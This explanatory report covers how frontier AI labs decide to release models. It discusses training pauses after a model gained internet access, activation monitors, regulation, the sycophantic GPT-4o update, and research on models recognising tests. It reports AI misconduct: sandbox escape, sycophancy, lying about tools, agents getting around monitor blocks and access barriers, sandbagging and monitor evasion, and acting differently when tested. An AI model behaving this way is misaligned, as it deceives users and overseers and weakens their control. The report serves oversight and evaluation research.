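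Internal use carries its own risks. Employees may connect a model to the internet, company messages and code, where a mistake can do more damage than in a sealed test. Models also help to build their successors. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* warns that a model could hide an unwelcome result or steer researchers towards a dead end. Such small acts are hard to catch in research, where nobody knows the right answer yet. Anthropic will experiment with waiting two weeks before it uses a new frontier model to train later ones, according to Johnson.

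OpenAI's new checks also cover training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models and stricter isolation of its research systems. Detectors now inspect the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. When these find a likely breach of a critical boundary, they alert staff, who are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers.

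OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 20 September a model in training got limited internet access through a fault in the network settings, and OpenAI stopped again, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The September breach suggests that a single review before training isn't enough, because the model found a gap even after OpenAI had tightened its isolation.

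A week after that breach, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because models' behaviour at each new level of capability is harder to predict than an aircraft's. Its guidelines, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include tamper-proof records of what agents do and limits on how often a model can recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop. They don't cover internal or public deployment, only training.

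The UK government's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage them. The institute wants to help write technical standards but isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers.

### What the law requires

In none of the three jurisdictions below does a developer need an official's approval before it releases a model.

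| | Main duties | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Evaluate the most capable general-purpose models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No approval in advance, but the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California (SB 53) | Publish a safety framework, report on new models, send the state assessments of the risks of internal use | None |
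| New York (RAISE Act, from 2027) | Nearly the same as California on internal use | None in the act's text on internal use, though a state department can issue regulations |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Developers who follow the act's Code of Practice give the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks around the time they put it on the market. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU can also remove a model already on the market, but the developer decides whether to release it in the first place.

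California's law requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The reports are confidential, and one state adviser reviews them. The law sets no minimum standard for what the reports describe. According to Transformer, the adviser could alert the attorney general if a report revealed an alarming risk, but even the governor couldn't compel the company to act on it. Illinois will require outside audits from January 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own safety plan and won't judge the plan's quality.

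These laws still have some effect because they make companies put their promises in writing, and regulators and courts can hold them to those promises. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to explain how its practices meet California's law and the EU's code. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over what the state describes as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The suit came after the alleged incidents, and a court has yet to rule on the claims.

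Congress is considering the AI Kill Switch Act, which would go further by requiring companies to maintain the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Amodei has suggested that new legislation could let the federal testing centre decide when developers must pause training.

### When anyone can download the model

Open-weight developers describe their training in detail but say much less about who approved the release and on what evidence. Their reports do include some safety tests. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that volunteers with Meta's model had no significant advantage over volunteers with only the internet in planning cyberattacks or attacks with chemical or biological weapons. DeepSeek rated R1's safety as moderate without an outside filter, about the same as an early version of GPT-4o, and considerably better with one, though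 the filter doesn't come with the weights.

A test of an open-weight model has to account for how users could modify it. Under OpenAI's framework, testers should try to elicit dangerous abilities by fine-tuning any model whose weights the company plans to publish. Before it released its open gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained a version on biology and cybersecurity material to imitate a determined attacker. That version didn't reach the framework's High capability threshold. But this was one team's attempt with the methods of the time, and people who downloaded the model can keep trying as methods improve.

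OpenAI had delayed that release for extra safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (The Hans India, *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*). The developer can publish a safer version, but it can't change or delete the copies on other people's computers or ban those who misuse them. When researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic had a new classifier in place within three weeks of the model's launch. If people used an open model with a comparable flaw for two years, the flaw would be exploitable for about 35 times as long.

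Publishing a model's weights removes most of the choices described above. A closed lab can release a model to a few partners, observe how they use it, and tighten or relax the restrictions. An open-weight developer can retrain the model or delay its release, but has little control once the weights are public. Before publishing, it therefore has to argue that the model is safe enough even without external safeguards, or that it adds little to what attackers can already download.

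### Companies as their own judges

The people who decide on a release also need the revenue from it. OpenAI paused some of its work in August, just after Anthropic had insisted that its own safety measures were solid enough that it didn't need to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. California's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. Basic facts about oversight can also be in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

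The companies answer that they do accept delays for safety. OpenAI said in November that its new safety measures slow its releases but make it more confident of proceeding safely, according to IT之家. Amodei, whom Johnson quotes, says Anthropic has accepted costly delays to both commercial release and internal use. Delaying internal use matters because a model could be dangerous before it is released. Transformer reports that leading researchers at frontier companies are preoccupied with preventing a model from escaping its sandbox and copying itself to a server outside the company's control.

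The delays are evidence that labs sometimes put safety ahead of revenue. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before its planned launch must have cost OpenAI money. But the public learns about such decisions only when a company announces them, and may learn late. OpenAI disclosed one incident with an internal model at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer. People outside the labs also can't tell how many models passed a review they should have failed.

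Outside assessors could help companies decide whether to release a model. In November OpenAI gave four organisations access to internal models, training data and monitoring systems. METR, for example, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the company hasn't provided it. Only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, mostly ones OpenAI has approved in advance, and none can read internal messages. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Anthropic has also brought in outside assessors, including METR and SecureBio. They can publish their findings, which may embarrass a company into delaying a release,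 but the companies haven't given them a vote on the decision.

Competition puts pressure on companies not to delay a release. Under its framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm that the rival has done so, announce the change and judge that overall risk won't meaningfully rise, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't rule one out, because each company could still lower its safeguards to just above those of the least careful company.

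As a remedy, OpenAI has proposed a set of shared limits. Before a model passed one, its developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and don't reflect gains from step-by-step reasoning, which account for much of what post-training adds. OpenAI has not specified how the limits would be enforced or what part governments would play.

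## Whether a passed test predicts behaviour after release

When a lab releases a model, it assumes the model will behave with users roughly as it did in tests. That assumption was wrong for a ChatGPT update in April 2025, and OpenAI has since measured how well it can forecast the behaviour of later models.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy*. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts,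 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly covered malicious users, with no test for sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | Some said that the model "felt" slightly off |

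Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style than about sycophancy. A few people were uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

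The user trial was a weak check on this update. Its measures included the same thumbs ratings that training had just begun to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a forum post from the time, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

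OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems with deception, hallucination or personality, even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. The new tests should catch another sycophantic update, but only the hands-on testing helps with a failure that nobody has yet written a test for.

### Models that recognise a test

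Even a test of the right behaviour can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and acts differently. Researchers look for this *evaluation awareness* by asking a model whether a transcript comes from a test, searching its written reasoning for remarks about testing, or checking its activations for signs that it recognises a test.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used the first method on 12 models, with 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. The researchers asked each model up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether the exchange served a practical need or measured performance. The transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. A randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen real conversation 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, and the newest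 model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google beat its predecessors.

These figures are closer to an upper limit on how often models recognise ordinary tests than to a measure of it, because a model that can spot a test when asked may never consider the question otherwise. They also depend on the source of the transcripts. In one comparison, every model judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic, so a developer could make a model look more or less aware by changing the mix of transcripts.

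A model can notice a test without mentioning it, so counting remarks about being tested in its reasoning gives only a lower limit on how often it notices. OpenAI reports that in Apollo Research's tests, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning contained such remarks in 50.6% of samples at maximum effort. At the next setting down, the figure was 41.1%, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. Anthropic also found significantly more of these remarks from Claude Sonnet 5 than from prior models.

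Researchers *steer* a model to find out whether recognising a test changes its behaviour. They strengthen or weaken the pattern in its activations linked to awareness of being tested. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did both to an open Nemotron model with 49 billion parameters. Strengthening awareness lowered the model's rate of self-preservation bias from 56.7% to 39.9%, so a model that suspects a test can look safer than it is. Weakening awareness barely changed the rate, but only 0.8% of the unsteered answers contained words about testing, so there may have been little awareness to remove.

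Claude Haiku 4.5 would have been a more revealing case, because it mentioned testing in 42.6% of its answers and showed the bias in only 12.7%. It may have less of the bias or may have hidden it, and the researchers had no steering results that could distinguish the two. Li and colleagues cite other experiments, including Anthropic's on its own models, in which steering did change safety-related behaviour.

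*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared versions of the open Olmo model from successive stages of training. Evaluation awareness was already present after pretraining, grew during supervised fine-tuning and then levelled off, but the effect of steering kept growing at every stage. Later training may therefore make a model's behaviour depend more on whether it detects a test, even if its ability to detect tests stops improving.

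Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, if the model concludes that nothing it does is real. The UK AI Security Institute couldn't tell whether this was why Astra attacked targets outside its task. This belief is dangerous when it is mistaken. According to OpenAI's system card for Astra, other developers' models have wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before going beyond their assigned task in real security incidents.

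### Replaying real conversations

An evaluator can avoid many of the clues that give a test away by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message.
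2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, and have a grader model count the known kinds.
4. After release, count them in the same way in real traffic and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their final forecasts before they looked at the real rates, though after the model's release, because they had improved the simulation in the meantime. The table shows six of the results, per 100,000 replies:

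| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating facts that its reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

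In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast of how often this would happen was 21 times too low, whereas reusing GPT-5.2's rate would have been about three times too low. The main cause seems to be that the simulation didn't reproduce the conditions in which the real product runs. When the researchers removed this source of error, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5. The method was better at discovering the behaviour than at forecasting its rate. In a retrospective test, an automated search of simulated replies would have found calculator hacking before it reached users in GPT-5.1.

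Most errors were much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Among 13 cases of forbidden content where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12. OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models fail, did so in 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses concerned extremist content. The difficult prompts produced no such failures in any of four successive models, while the real rate varied between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies.

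The assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2 was a harder baseline to beat. The simulation's forecast was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall on the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed substantially, but in only 3 of the other 9. The simulation is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a wrong forecast would do the most harm.

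GPT-5.2 found the simulated conversations about as lifelike as real ones. Williams and colleagues gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked it to classify them. They also searched the original reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about graders or monitoring:

| Source of transcripts | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
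|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| Four ability tests | 98.89% to 100% | 0% | 0.84% to 29.06% |

The first column records what GPT-5.2 answered when asked whether a conversation was a test. Its simple average for the six groups of standard tests is 99.72%, but this doesn't show that the model recognised nearly every test while working on it. The clues were often obvious, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

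Agents are harder to simulate because their tools read and change files and websites. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. When the imitating model could consult the original run, the project's code, past tool responses and read-only services, a judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these sources, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

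The result was less convincing with Astra. A judge picked its simulated runs as real 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of testing in 9.6% of them, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model mentioned testing, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than its predecessor, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. Stated awareness of testing therefore doesn't explain Astra's better result, though unstated awareness could.

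Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with 100,000 chats from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

### When the test becomes training data

Suppose red-teamers try 100 attacks and 30 succeed. The developer trains the model to resist those 30, repeats the test and sees no failures. The model may have learned to recognise the tricks in any form, or only those 30 prompts, and repeating the test can't distinguish the two. If 25 of the next 100 new attacks succeed, the model mostly memorised the old prompts. Old attacks are still useful for checking that later training hasn't undone a fix, and OpenAI reruns them for this purpose.

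One remedy is to keep some attackers out of training. OpenAI did this with the automated attacker that wrote half of the fixed jailbreak prompts in Astra's test. Even if all of Astra's failures were on those prompts, it would have resisted about 96% of the attacker's severe biology prompts and 83% of its prompts about cyberattacks. Astra's training must therefore have carried over to attacks it hadn't seen, at least to those from another of OpenAI's automated attackers.

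Outside testers provide a harder check. OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red both to train Astra to resist injected instructions and to test it internally. In the internal tests, the share of hidden instructions resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures became about 18 times rarer. On attacks from Gray Swan's public competitions, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27% for Astra's predecessor to 8.5% for Astra, about a threefold drop. The failure rates aren't comparable across the two tests, but Astra made real progress on both, and far more on the one that resembles its training.

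A developer can also write new tests after training has finished, as OpenAI did twice for Astra. In one test, a monitor has just blocked an agent's command. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra never did. In the other, the agent meets a barrier such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Astra did better than Sol on both tests, but its perfect score on the first would have been a poor guide to how it behaved on the second.

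Keeping test items private prevents a model from seeing the answers before the test. Seeing them beforehand probably helped Astra with the known browser flaws in ExploitBench. No remedy lasts indefinitely, however. Once a developer trains on a held-out attack, it needs a new one for testing, and OpenAI has retired two older injection tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

### Tests that make a model look weaker

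*Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show what it can do, through suitable prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. If a test elicits ability poorly, a dangerous model can pass. For example, if the set-up had drawn out only half of Astra's correct answers to the virology questions, Astra would have scored 27.9% instead of 55.8%, below OpenAI's warning level of 31%. Similarly, weak safeguards can pass a test if the attacks used on them are weak. Only a success is conclusive evidence of what a model can do, because a failure may just mean that the tester didn't find the right method.

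An earlier study chose five questions that worked well for GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead chose the best questions for each model, which raised the chance of ranking a test above a real conversation by up to 8 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 91%, while GPT-5.4 hardly gained. An evaluator who used the same questions for every model could therefore have judged a model less aware when the questions just suited it badly.

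A simple error can distort a score too. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's published health scores 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Astra can do this when told to, and can evade monitors built to detect it. A low score and a monitor that flags nothing are therefore weaker evidence of low capability than they used to be, though this doesn't show that Astra sandbags unprompted. Testers can partly compensate by testing versions of the model that don't refuse requests and by fine-tuning the model on the dangerous task, as OpenAI did before it published gpt-oss.

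### Which failures the tests caught

Forecasts have worked best for failures that are fairly common, visible in a single reply and likely to arise in conversations people already have. The clearest success was forecasting the rise in GPT-5.4's rate of lying about tools, which tripled. Across three releases and 20 categories, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, although much of that correlation reflects the large differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour.

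Tests have done worse with failures that depend on the product's tools, such as calculator hacking, and perhaps with those that develop over time. Emotional reliance is the behaviour in the forecast table closest to the GPT-4o problem. Its rate rose by a factor of two and a half, although the simulation had predicted a slight fall. The simulation evaluates one reply at a time, which seems a poor way to observe a developing relationship, but early trials with several turns brought no meaningful improvement.

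Tests before release mostly can't measure rare failures. OpenAI says its simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service that handled a billion messages a day would have 5,000 failures daily.

Deliberate attacks are hard to forecast for another reason, because past conversations don't contain the methods people will invent after release. The best-documented example is the bypass Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Tests before launch correctly showed that a bypass was hard to find, but they didn't show how long finding one would take when many more people were looking.

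A forecast that is correct at release can later become outdated. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more while a model was in use than between that model and its successor, partly because OpenAI changes system prompts and other settings after release. Developers also revise their broader judgements. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests.
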